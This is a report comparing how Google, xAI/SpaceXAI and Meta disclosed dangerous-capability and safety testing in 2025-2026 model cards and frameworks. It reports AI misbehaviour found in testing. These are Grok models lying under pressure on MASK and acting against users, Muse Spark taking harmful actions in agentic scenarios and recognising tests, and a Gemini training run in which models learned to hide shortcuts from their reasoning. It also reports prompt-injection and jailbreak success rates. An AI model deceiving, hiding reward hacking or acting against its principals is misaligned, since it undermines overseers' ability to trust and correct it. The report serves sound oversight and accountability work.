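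### Shorter cards in 2026

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) covers severe harm in a few paragraphs and a table, and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail. Google wrote that the model was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, but did not say by how much. It gave figures for machine-learning research and manipulation, and named no outside testers.

In 2026, Google published model cards for four models in its faster and cheaper Flash line. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index dates them to 19 May (3.5 Flash), 21 July (3.6 Flash), 13 August (3.7 Flash) and 2 September (3.8 Flash).

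In *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind relied on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It argued that the new model had no "material increases in performance" in the areas its framework covers, and so was unlikely to reach a critical capability level (CCL). It ran extra cyber tests but gave no scores.

A benchmark result in the same card gives some reason to question this argument. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 42.6%. Google's conclusion may still be right, because engineering is only part of the machine-learning research that the framework covers, and a model can improve at it without coming close to replacing a research team. But Google should have explained why a 21-point gain was not material, or published a new RE-Bench score.

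Google tested the next model more fully. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) has the same date as the model's announcement, *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* (Doshi, 2026), so readers did not have to wait for the safety verdicts. Some of the experts who tested the model for CBRN risks got accurate, usable information covering every stage of an attack in both scenarios they tried. Google still placed the model below the critical capability level (CCL) because the average result was modest and the experts had to steer the model to get certain details.

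Google stated this important finding plainly, but did not say how many experts took part, how many succeeded or what "modest" meant. It promised a full framework report "shortly", so at launch the public again received the conclusion before the evidence. The delay was less serious than in April 2025 because readers at least knew that the model had set off two alerts.

### Alerts without a published cut-off

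Google discloses when a model reaches an alert threshold, but the text of the 2025 and 2026 documents compared here does not give the score that triggers the alert. This omission matters for RE-Bench, on which Google reported average scores of 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in its May 2025 card, 0.96 for Deep Think, 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode.

In May 2025, Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro was "still far from matching human performance" on the test. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score was higher than that of the human-written solutions. On one task, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google DeepMind wrote that the average was still below the alert threshold, but readers could not tell how much the next model would have to improve to reach it.

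Google may have no single number to publish for CBRN weapons, because it describes that decision as a holistic judgement by experts. But it compares the average RE-Bench score directly with a threshold, so a cut-off presumably exists for that test. RE-Bench is public, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use that cut-off.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Argon first to cybersecurity defenders, as Riley (2026) reported on 30 September in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced general access on 13 October in *Gemini 4 Argon*, and Google's index gives the same date for the model card. Unlike with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the wider public therefore did not have to wait for a card.

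Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers far more than the model card of 16 April 2025. Google assessed the model for risks from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and the report separately describes independent outside testing for each of the first three. Google also examined how well its safeguards withstood jailbreaks, and whether the model recognised CBRN tests and deliberately did badly on them. It found that Argon did not significantly speed up AI research from end to end, though AI was starting to automate parts of it.

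Google also disclosed a training mistake in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In one run, it accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering this themselves. The disclosure is also useful to other developers, who might otherwise train their models to hide the behaviour they are trying to prevent.

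## Whether xAI's later documents added depth

xAI's first model card came late, but it contained scores from dangerous-capability evaluations, and so did the cards that followed up to August 2026. Over that year the cards grew from about 7 pages to about 40. Most of the extra pages covered coding, office work and engineering. By the end, xAI had stopped publishing human baselines for its biology tests and an audit of the model's behaviour that it had run in April 2026.

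| Model | Date of card | Dishonest answers on MASK | Correct answers on virology test | CyBench hacking challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | 60% (business version), 71% (web version) | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | 28.7% | 22.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 47%, or 63% without reasoning | 54.5% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 49%, or 46% without reasoning | 61% | 39% |
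| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | 54% | 53% |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67%, with new grading | 65.5% | Not given |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026, revised 17 August | 1.90%, with new grading | 67.4% | Not given |

On MASK, a test of honesty, a low score is good. On the other two tests, a high score means the model could be more useful to an attacker. Because xAI changed the MASK test in 2026, the drop from 43% to below 2% does not show that Grok became that much more honest.

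### The first card

xAI published Grok 4's model card six weeks after releasing the model. The company ran the capability tests without the model's safeguards. Both versions of Grok 4 scored far above the human experts' 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The business version also scored 47% at finding mistakes in biological laboratory protocols, compared with 38.4% for experts. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and added filters to block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons.

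For biology, xAI disclosed which danger it had tested for, how it ran the test, the score and the baseline. Google's card of 16 April had included none of this. The virology figures still call for some caution, because xAI used only the text questions from the test and did not say whether the experts had answered the same ones. It also did not explain why two versions of one model differed by 11 points.

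The card was weaker on cyberattacks. It gave Grok 4's result on CyBench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, without a human or earlier score for comparison. To reassure readers, xAI cited outside testing, which it said had found Grok 4 worse than a human professional at carrying out a whole attack. But it gave no score from that testing, and it later deleted the name of the tester, the UK AI Security Institute.

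xAI did not test radiological or nuclear capabilities at all. It argued that governments restrict the relevant information, which makes it less likely that models have learned it, and closely monitor the materials. This is a reasonable argument about Grok 4, but Stein-Perlman pointed out that it implies no future model will ever have such capabilities. The card also contained no test of whether Grok 4 could automate AI research, which Google had covered in its May card.

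### A release limit based on lying

On the same day, xAI published the finished version of its safety framework, long after the deadline set in its February draft. The framework has two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest on fewer than 1 in 2 questions in the MASK benchmark.

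Neither condition limits what a model knows, so Grok could answer every virology question correctly and still pass if it refused the restricted questions and did not lie too often. xAI was relying on its safeguards, which makes sense for a model that already outscores experts. Readers then need evidence that the safeguards withstand determined attackers, but xAI reported results only from fixed sets of harmful requests. In ordinary chat, Grok 4 complied with at most 1% of these. Stein-Perlman reported that after the card came out, the model still answered a direct request for instructions on making the nerve agent sarin, although it later stopped doing so.

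The MASK condition concerns loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. The test has 1,000 questions and works in three steps:

1. The tester puts the model in a situation that rewards lying. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.
2. In a separate conversation, the tester asks neutrally, to find out what the model believes.
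3. The tester compares the answers. If the model has a consistent belief and contradicted it under pressure, the answer counts as a lie.

Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions. The other 57% counts as "not lying", a category that covers evasive answers and questions on which the model has no settled belief, as well as honest answers.

On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman wrote that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". He worries most about a model that secretly pursues its own goals while behaving well enough for its developer to trust it. Such a model would have good reason to be honest during a test. A model that invents mammoths for a tourist is playing its assigned role, which is closer to excessive obedience than to rebellion. He added that a limit of 50% would be far too high even if the test were relevant.

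His argument is a convincing criticism of the release condition, but the test is still worth running, because a model that readily lies for whoever writes its instructions could, for example, help run a scam. xAI conceded part of his point when it warned in the framework that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test.

xAI soon supplied further evidence against the limit. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company reported that three extra sentences in the model's instructions, mainly telling it to answer truthfully, cut its dishonesty rate from 47% to 21%. If a few sentences can halve the score, it probably reveals little about any deeper aims the model may have. xAI had not put such a request for honesty in the instructions it deployed.

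### Two results above the limit

xAI exceeded its own limit almost immediately. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a model designed for programming.

xAI offered two reasons for releasing it anyway. It did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, and the model was weaker than Grok 4 on every dangerous capability it had measured. It also suggested that its safety training had contributed to the high score, by teaching the model to answer any request that did not show clear intent to do something prohibited.

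The model's weakness is the better reason, because a weak model can do less damage whether or not it lies. The point about expected use conflicts with the rest of the card, where xAI wrote that it ran most of the same tests as on Grok 4 because people could use the model for general chat. Stein-Perlman also wondered why the risk of losing control would not apply to a coding agent. Such agents run programs and change files, so they have more chances to cause trouble than a chatbot does.

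The MASK condition applied to all models, including weak or specialised ones. Elsewhere in the December 2025 version of the framework, xAI (2025) said that the benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks identified by one benchmark. It could have made that argument for Grok Code Fast 1, but in the model's card it did not claim an exception or mention the limit.

Grok 4 Fast went over the limit in one of its two modes. It scored 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it skipped that step to save time. xAI recommended the reasoning mode for uses where truthfulness matters, but again did not mention the limit. The faster mode still scored 54% with the extra sentences about honesty.

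Outsiders could catch both results because xAI had published the scores and the limit. Google did not publish its alert cut-offs, so outsiders could not check its results against them. xAI's limit was a poor measure of danger, but it let the public check whether the company followed its own rule.

### Grok 4.1 and the English-only tests

xAI admitted in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that its earlier refusal results were wrong. It had said they covered thousands of harmful requests in six languages, but because of a settings mistake, it had tested only the English ones. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the harmful requests in its reasoning mode and 5% without reasoning, compared with 0% in the Grok 4 card.

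xAI deserves credit for admitting the mistake, which outsiders could hardly have found without access to the test. But for three months, the Grok 4 card gave readers a false picture of how the model behaved in Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. xAI did not publish corrected figures for Grok 4 in the new card, so it is unclear how far off the old ones were.

Grok 4.1 scored 49% on MASK, one point below the limit and six points worse than Grok 4. xAI wrote that training the model to be honest had reduced its lying. That may be true relative to the same model before the training, but the card doesn't include that comparison.

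xAI also reported for the first time how often its filter missed questions seeking restricted knowledge. The filter is a separate program that screens requests before the model answers them.

| Restricted subject | Missed when asked directly | Missed when the request contained an attack on the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3% | 20% |
| Chemistry | 0% | 12% |

These figures are relevant to the framework's other release condition, that the model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. The filter would meet that limit on direct questions but not under attack, and the framework does not specify which case counts. Even when the filter misses a question, the model may still refuse to answer it. xAI did not say in the card whether Grok 4.1 met the condition.

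xAI improved the capability table by adding three biology tests and printing human scores beside all the biology and chemistry results. Grok 4.1, for example, answered 34% of questions about scientific figures correctly, while people answered 77%. xAI warned that these human scores probably understate what specialists can do in their own field.

### Grok 4.20 and the alignment audit

The main addition in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is an automated alignment audit. An auditing program generates detailed situations that put the model under pressure, and xAI measures how often the model does something harmful. In one kind of test, the model learns that the people it works for are doing something very unethical, such as deliberately flooding a village, and xAI checks whether it acts against them without being asked.

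The audit comes closer than MASK to measuring the danger Stein-Perlman described, because it tests what a model does when it can act. Grok 4.20 worked against its user in 14% of the relevant scenarios, down from 23% for Grok 4. But when its instructions encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32% of cases, up from 16%. xAI attributed this increase to the model's improved ability to follow instructions. In 9% of the audits, the model said it suspected it was being tested, and xAI acknowledged that the model might have suspected this at other times without saying so.

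Outside evaluators tested an early version of the model for refusals, deception and scheming. xAI did not name them or report what they found.

This card listed Grok 4's virology score as 55%, down from 60% in the first card and the Grok 4.1 card. The score possibly changed because xAI had begun to include questions with images, since it no longer stated that it used only the text questions. If so, Grok 4.20's score of 54% is not comparable with Grok 4.1's 61%, and the apparent decline may not reflect a drop in ability.

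The card's best result is open to a similar doubt. xAI reported that dishonesty fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for the new model, which it called "significantly more honest". But it tested the new model on a modified version of MASK, and the 43% matches the figure it had published for Grok 4 on the original version. Unless Grok 4 scored the same on both versions, some of the improvement may come from the change to the test.

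Grok 4.20 was much easier to hijack than Grok 4 or Grok 4.1. AgentDojo tests whether an attacker can plant instructions that divert a model from its task, for example to send out private data. These attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4, 5% against Grok 4.1 in its reasoning mode and 33% against Grok 4.20. On AgentHarm, which asks models to carry out malicious tasks, violations rose from 14% for Grok 4 to 30% for Grok 4.20. xAI wrote that its safety training could "greatly improve" resistance to attack. As in the Grok 4.1 card, it published the new scores without the old ones, so readers had to open the earlier cards to see the decline.

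xAI had also reused some text without checking it against the new results. It wrote that Grok 4.20 did worse than people on CloningScenarios, a test about copying genes, which had been true of Grok 4.1. In the table, Grok 4.20 scored 67% and people scored 60%.

xAI had earlier reassured readers that Grok was worse at hacking than human professionals. For Grok 4.20, which solved 53% of the CyBench challenges, it argued instead that the model did not exceed other leading models' abilities. That comparison is relevant to how much danger one more model adds. But if every developer relied on it, all their models could become dangerous together without any developer reporting a problem.

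### Grok 4.5 and a card revised within a week

xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026, before its next major release, in connection with its acquisition by SpaceX, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, complained that it came without a model card. The article is a weak source, since its byline describes the writer as a "Forkast mind" and the site may use machine-written reporting. But SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) supports the complaint, since it is dated 14 July, six days after the launch. The wait was much shorter than the 42 days for Grok 4, but the card was still missing while many people were deciding whether to use the model.

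SpaceXAI described the card's primary purpose as showing where the model was most useful. The card gave little context for its safety results. Grok 4.3 had been available since at least 27 May, the date Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* page gives for its preview on that platform. SpaceXAI compared the card's model with Grok 4.3 on some commercial tests but on none of the safety tests, so readers could not tell whether Grok had become more or less dangerous.

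SpaceXAI revised its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) on 20 July without listing the changes. Several differences between the first and revised versions affect how far readers can trust the figures.

| Item | 14 July version | 20 July version |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for a test of hazardous biology and chemistry knowledge | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
| Grok 4.5's scores on that test | 90.9% and 87.3% | 90.9% and 87.3% |
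| Claude Opus 4.8's score on CyberGym, a hacking test | 0.0% | 78.1% |
| Model that scored 44.0% on a coding test, DeepSWE 1.1 | Grok 4.3 | GLM 5.2, from another company |
| Grok 4.5's score on a search test, DeepSearchQA | 85.3% | 38.4% |

The change in test conditions matters most for safety, because refusals can lower the scores. The scores are identical under both descriptions, which suggests that SpaceXAI corrected the description without rerunning the test, but the company did not explain the change.

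The change to the CyberGym result was a clear improvement. SpaceXAI had tested Grok without safeguards, while Claude Opus 4.8, from its rival Anthropic, had scored zero because it refused the tasks. The comparison made Grok look far more capable than a model that was nearly its equal. In the revision, SpaceXAI used Anthropic's own figure for Claude without safeguards.

The new DeepSearchQA figure is probably a mistake. It matches Grok 4.5's score on a different test in the same card, and in August SpaceXAI again reported the result as 85.3%. A search test does not measure safety, but the company appears to have introduced a large error while revising a document that readers could not check.

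### Grok 4.6: eleven pages out of forty

It is less clear whether Grok 4.6 launched with a card. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) claimed it was the second release in a row without one. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day of the launch. That does not prove the card was published that day, because the company had edited its Grok 4 card in August 2025 without changing its date. But the Grok 4.6 card was revised on 17 August, so any delay was probably less than a week.

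This time SpaceXAI listed its changes, which was better than the unexplained edits in July. It said it had corrected results on HackerBench, self-harm, MASK and "LAB", but did not give the old figures, so readers of the revised card cannot tell whether the errors had made the model look safer or more dangerous. "LAB" probably refers to a legal test that SpaceXAI abbreviates that way, but the card also has results from a biology test called LAB-Bench.

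About 21 pages cover coding, office work, engineering, AI research and search, while 11 cover safety. Most of the first Grok card's seven pages covered safety, so the safety material grew much less than the overall length did.

Some of the new material is useful. SpaceXAI compared Grok 4.6 with Grok 4.5 on almost every safety test and included results that got worse. The share of attacks that worked rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on StrongREJECT, a set of jailbreaks, but fell from 0.73% to 0.04% on a broader set. The company also named Scale AI as the outside firm that ran its radiological and nuclear tests. Those tests measure whether the model refuses questions on these subjects, so they did not fill the first card's gap in capability testing.

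This card presented research automation as a selling point. SpaceXAI asked an early version of Grok 4.6 to speed up the company's chat service. In five hours, the model worked through 297 possible improvements and proposed seven code changes. The company now uses three of them, which made two stages of the service 1.5% and 3.1% faster. SpaceXAI published more detail about this experiment than about most of its biology tests. However, it did not discuss what level of this ability would worry it, whereas Google sets a critical capability level for this kind of ability.

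Other safety information had disappeared since April:

- **The alignment audit.** SpaceXAI did not include one for Grok 4.5 or Grok 4.6.
- **AgentDojo and AgentHarm.** Grok 4.20 had done much worse than Grok 4 on both. The company was now selling Grok mainly as an agent that acts on a user's behalf, which made these tests more relevant, and readers could not find out whether it had fixed the problem.
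- **CyBench.** New hacking tests replaced it, and SpaceXAI did not run the old one alongside them to connect the results.
- **Manipulation.** In its June 2026 framework, the company named harmful manipulation as one of four main risks. It published no test of the model's ability to manipulate people in either summer card.
- **Human baselines.** Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, but the card does not mention that experts had scored about 22%.

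SpaceXAI also disclosed more about some outside testers than others. It named the firms that ran its coding and office tests, often on the same page as the result. For cyberattacks, it wrote that outsiders had tested the model without restrictions and "corroborated" its findings, but it did not name them or give their scores. Some may have asked for anonymity, but that would not explain why their scores were left out.

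### Thresholds without numbers

By July 2026, the limit on dishonesty no longer decided whether SpaceXAI could release a model. The Grok 4.5 card described MASK as an indicator that the company tracked "rather than a pass/fail result". The company had also stopped counting an answer as a lie if the model was obviously playing a role. This correction is sensible, because saying something false in an obvious role is not lying. But the company did not publish a score under the old rules, so readers cannot tell how much of the score's fall from 27% to 0.67% came from the new grading.

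The framework changed in the same direction. The December 2025 version kept both numerical conditions. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 set out a fuller process for assessing risks, including studies with people and monitoring after release (xAI, 2026). xAI promised to release a model only if the risks were "acceptable" and referred to tiers for each type of risk, but the framework's section on deciding what is acceptable gives no figures and does not describe the tiers.

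Readers cannot check SpaceXAI's main conclusion about Grok 4.6's biological risk. The company wrote that the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds for hazardous knowledge and would therefore give little practical help to someone already trained. But the framework's sections on weapons and acceptable risk contain no threshold for such knowledge. The December version had two numerical conditions, but they measured refusals and honesty.

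The verdict is also hard to reconcile with what the company wrote a year earlier. In August 2025, it described Grok 4's biology capabilities as "expert-level" and well above human baselines, based on virology scores of 60% and 71%. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4%, but the company now called the danger limited. There may be a good explanation, such as new evidence that models with high scores on written tests do not help people much in a laboratory, but SpaceXAI did not offer one. Its conclusion also covers only people who already have training.

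## Whether Meta's later documents added depth

Meta appears never to have published a dangerous-capability report on Llama 4. It later released some biology and chemistry scores for Maverick, the larger of the two models, but only as comparisons in a 2026 report on a newer model, Muse Spark. For Muse Spark itself, Meta published test results, expert baselines and a worrying conclusion about weapons. But people can't download Muse Spark, so Meta has yet to report this fully on a downloadable model like Llama 4.

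### Llama 4's scores, a year late

Stanford CRFM's December 2025 record of Meta's disclosures includes no dangerous-capability results for Llama 4. Meta's *Llama 4* page, which still offered both models for download in August 2026, does not include any either. *The Llama 4 Herd* is an independent survey, and its benchmark tables come from Meta's original card. Readers could easily mistake it for the missing technical report because it has an appendix naming hundreds of Meta contributors.

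Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, finally supplied some figures for Maverick, 388 days after the model's release. It charted Maverick's results on several of the tests Meta also ran on Muse Spark.

| Test | What it measures | Llama 4 Maverick | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 26.1% | 49.7% |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | Practical knowledge of dangerous pathogens | 44.9% | 55.7% |
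| WMDP-Bio | Knowledge of biology that people could misuse | 85.9% | 88.4% |
| WMDP-Chem | Knowledge of chemistry that people could misuse | 77.1% | 85.6% |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 64.7% | 87.3% |
| BioDesign Tools | Using biology software, averaged over five tasks | 17.7 out of 100 | 46.2 out of 100 |

The virology score is slightly above the 22.1% that xAI reported for human experts, though the two companies may not have used the same questions. It is well below the 35% and 44% that OpenAI's o1 and o3 scored in the same format, so Maverick was probably not among the most dangerous models of its time. On BioDesign Tools, Maverick scored zero on three of the five tasks. Meta first used that test in early 2025, around the time it released Llama 4, so it may have had some reassuring results to include in the original card.

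These scores are still a poor substitute for a report on Llama 4. Meta did not test what an attacker could achieve by retraining the models, because it assumed that users had no access to the weights. That assumption holds for Muse Spark, but users do have access to Maverick's weights. Meta's summary tables also give no cyberattack scores for Maverick. Meta had been more open about the previous generation of models. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes tests of whether Llama 3 could deceive people, assist human hackers or carry out attacks by itself.

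### Why results matter more for a model anyone can download

A company that keeps control of its model can correct some mistakes, filter answers, watch for suspicious users and withdraw the model. For example, when an outside team found a few working jailbreaks for Muse Spark, Meta fixed most of them in its Meta AI assistant before launch.

None of this works on a copy running on someone else's computer. Amazon, Cloudflare and Microsoft have also offered Llama 4, so Meta could not recall the model by closing its own download page.

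Users can also retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing, so a developer might instead try to weaken the model's dangerous knowledge before release. NTIA, a US agency that advises the government on telecommunications policy, thought this might work, but warned that experts had a limited understanding of how well different safeguards perform. A developer using this method would therefore need to show that it had worked.

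Meta has argued that openness is a form of transparency, because outsiders can test a downloadable model. Openness does help independent researchers, who can retrain Llama 4 and study it in ways that Meta does not allow with Muse Spark. But they can start only after the model's release, when a bad result can no longer prevent it.

### What Meta had planned to test

Meta (2025) published its first safety framework in February, two months before Llama 4. The framework listed six catastrophic outcomes, three involving cyberattacks or fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons. Meta would check whether a model had the skills needed to cause them, then investigate further if it did.

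The framework had three risk levels. Meta would release a "moderate" model, withhold a "high" one, and stop developing a "critical" one if it could not reduce the risk.

| What Meta planned | What Meta reported in the Llama 4 card |
|---|---|
| Test for the skills needed in cyber and weapons scenarios | Tests in both areas, but a conclusion only on cyberattacks |
| Run studies with people, where a model needed closer assessment | No mention of such a study |
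| Allow for tools an attacker might add to the model | No mention of such tools |
| Assign a risk level | No risk level |
| Share information about its evaluations, including in model cards | A description of the tests without scores |

Meta may have done all the planned testing, and it never promised in the framework to publish scores. But it could have stated Llama 4's risk level in one sentence. Under its own rules, releasing the model implied a "moderate" rating, unless Meta thought the framework did not apply.

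The framework was also unclear about which models it covered. In the introduction, Meta included models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, but in the glossary it included only models that "exceed" them. Llama 4 trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro on difficult science questions, so it could easily have fallen outside the narrower definition.

Meta defined an uplift study as comparing people who had the new model with people who could still use textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". By this measure, Llama 4 would provide no uplift if another chatbot already gave a novice the same help, however dangerous that help was. This baseline has the same weakness as xAI's later argument that Grok 4.20 did not exceed other leading models' abilities. Readers of the Llama 4 card could not tell whether Meta's conclusion on cyberattacks depended on such a comparison.

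### Muse Spark and the disclosure checklist

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. *Life After Llama* describes the closed model as a turn away from Meta's earlier strategy of releasing weights.

| Question | What Meta disclosed about Muse Spark |
|---|---|
| Which dangers? | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| How? | A description of each weapons test, with the treatment of refusals and any tools |
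| What score? | Scores in all three areas |
| What baseline? | Rival models, and human experts on some biology tests |
| What threshold? | Cut-offs for individual weapons tasks, but none for the overall verdict |
| Who checked which version? | Apollo Research tested the model's behaviour; four named consultancies supported the weapons work |

This is a great improvement on the Llama 4 card, but the consultancies did not provide an independent check. They helped Meta design its weapons tests and interpret the results. Meta did not say that any of them repeated the tests and reached their own conclusions.

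The report is dated 20 days after the launch, nearly as long as the 22 days Google took to publish its first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. Meta may have published an earlier version, because its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), dated launch day, refers to the report as if it were already public.

Meta wrote in that announcement that its results "demonstrate strong safeguards". It left out the most important finding, which was that it had judged the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before adding those safeguards.

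### How Meta reached the "high risk" verdict

Standard biology exams measure a model's grasp of useful science, but much of that science has harmless uses. Meta therefore worked with the consultancy Faculty on 44 tasks that would normally hold back a real attacker. Some involved making or releasing a chemical or biological agent, and others planning and secrecy.

Even a version of Muse Spark without safety training sometimes refused these tasks, so Meta used a jailbreak to get answers. It then scored up to ten answers per task against a marking scheme written by experts. Meta classed an average score of at least 50% as "possibly enabling" an attacker, and at least 70% as "likely enabling".

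| Type of task | Muse Spark: tasks scoring at least 50% | Best downloadable model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

The last column may be the most alarming result in the report. A model that anyone could download did about as well as Muse Spark, which Meta considered too dangerous to release without safeguards. Meta identified that model only as "OSS Model A", which is defensible because naming it would tell attackers which model to download.

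The comparison is not quite fair, because Meta also used OSS Model A to grade all the answers, including that model's own, which may have inflated its scores. The tests probably understate what both models could do, since neither could search the internet or use other tools. Meta also dropped a measure of critical failures because its experts disagreed about what should count as one.

Under the 2025 definition of uplift, Meta might have argued that Muse Spark added little to what OSS Model A already offered. That argument is harder to make under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier framework in April 2026. Meta now decides whether a catastrophic outcome would be new by comparing it with what people could do without general-purpose AI.

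Meta described some of its results incorrectly. It wrote that Muse Spark reached the 50% mark on 53% of the biological tasks, but its chart shows 8 out of 16. It also claimed that the model matched or beat its peers on all but one of the BioDesign tasks, but Muse Spark trailed on a second task too, scoring 60 while the three leading rivals scored between 80 and 100. Neither error changes the verdict, and readers can catch both because Meta published the figures.

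The cyber results were less worrying. Muse Spark solved 70% of isolated challenges but completed none of the ten attacks that required it to break into several machines. Meta rated the cyber risk "moderate or lower".

Meta gave the same rating to loss of control, although Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases on a test called Agentic Misalignment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Meta reasoned that Muse Spark lacked the abilities needed to escape oversight.

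### Whether the safeguards justify the release

In the 2025 framework, Meta labelled the "high" level "do not release". The 2026 label is "deploy with mitigations", which means Meta can release such a model if safeguards reduce its risk to "moderate or lower". The change may be smaller in practice than it appears, because staff were also supposed to reduce a "high" model's risk to moderate under the older framework. But the decision to release Muse Spark clearly depended on its safeguards working.

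Meta published some good evidence that its later documents added depth. Its assistant refused 98% of harmful requests in BioTIER, a set of 501 questions about dangerous biology, and still refused more than 92% with each of five common jailbreaks.

Those jailbreaks used fixed templates, whereas a determined attacker would change tactics after each refusal. In a separate test of general harmful requests, an attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The test left out the assistant's extra filters, so it does not show how easily someone could get weapons advice from the finished product. But Meta had not yet run adaptive attacks in its chemical and biological tests, and said only that it planned to investigate them.

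Meta also relied on monitoring and other protections. It did not fully describe them, to avoid helping people evade them. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders cannot check the final "moderate" rating.

Apollo Research also found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model Apollo had previously examined. Meta investigated whether this affected the results and found evidence of changed behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities. It disclosed the problem in the report's opening summary.

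### What Meta now promises to publish

In the 2026 framework, Meta commits to publishing a report for each new frontier release, whether closed or downloadable. The reports are to include evaluation results and comparisons with human experts where available, and to describe the access given to outside evaluators. Meta may remove trade secrets and other sensitive details, but says it will explain the removals when it can do so safely. In 2025 it had promised only to keep sharing "relevant information".

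Meta is still vague about when it will publish reports. It promises them "in a timely manner", although elsewhere in the framework it refers to a report published "alongside" the release.

Meta has continued to produce these reports. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version that uses several AI agents to work on a problem. In July, Meta (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.1 was also "high risk" before safeguards.

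A downloadable frontier model would be a harder test of the new policy. Meta says it will update a report if it releases the weights of a previously closed model. Muse Spark's report would need substantial revision, because the model's "moderate" rating depends on safeguards that people could remove from a downloaded copy, and Meta has not reported what the model could do after malicious retraining.

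## Whether outside ratings and new laws show a lasting change

Google and Meta told the public much more about severe risks in 2026 than they had in April 2025, but they did so under their own policies, which they can change. Outside ratings could make the improvement last by embarrassing companies that start disclosing less, and laws could do so by penalising them. So far the ratings do not show a general rise in openness. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids late or missing model cards like those of 2025, but a company could probably comply by publishing little more than its conclusion about a model's risks.

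### What the ratings reward

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items that a developer might disclose about how it built, tested and distributed its flagship model. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have run the index since 2023. For the 2025 edition, they invited companies to submit reports and gathered the information themselves for six, including Anthropic and xAI.

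For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), a panel of experts graded the safety practices of eight companies in six domains, two of which relate to model cards.

| Company | Stanford score out of 100, 2025 | Change since 2024 | Institute's grade for risk assessment, December 2025 | Institute's grade for information sharing, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | B | A- |
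| Google | 41 | −6 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | B | B |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | D | D- |
| xAI | 14 | Not scored in 2024 | D | C |

IBM came first in the Stanford ratings with 95, and xAI tied for last, but these totals depend little on how companies report weapons tests. Only five of the 100 items are listed under risks, and a sixth covers whether the company discloses its risk thresholds. A developer could report every dangerous-capability test perfectly and gain only a few points.

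To earn the point for risk evaluation, a company has to publish informative results when it releases the model. Stanford wanted precise figures, which is why Meta did not get the point for Llama 4. The items on outside evaluators seem less demanding, because their short definitions require a company to say who the evaluators were but not what they found.

Wan and colleagues concluded that companies run many evaluations on their flagship models but give outsiders little help in judging them. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, which matters because a model that has already seen the answers can score well without having the skill being tested.

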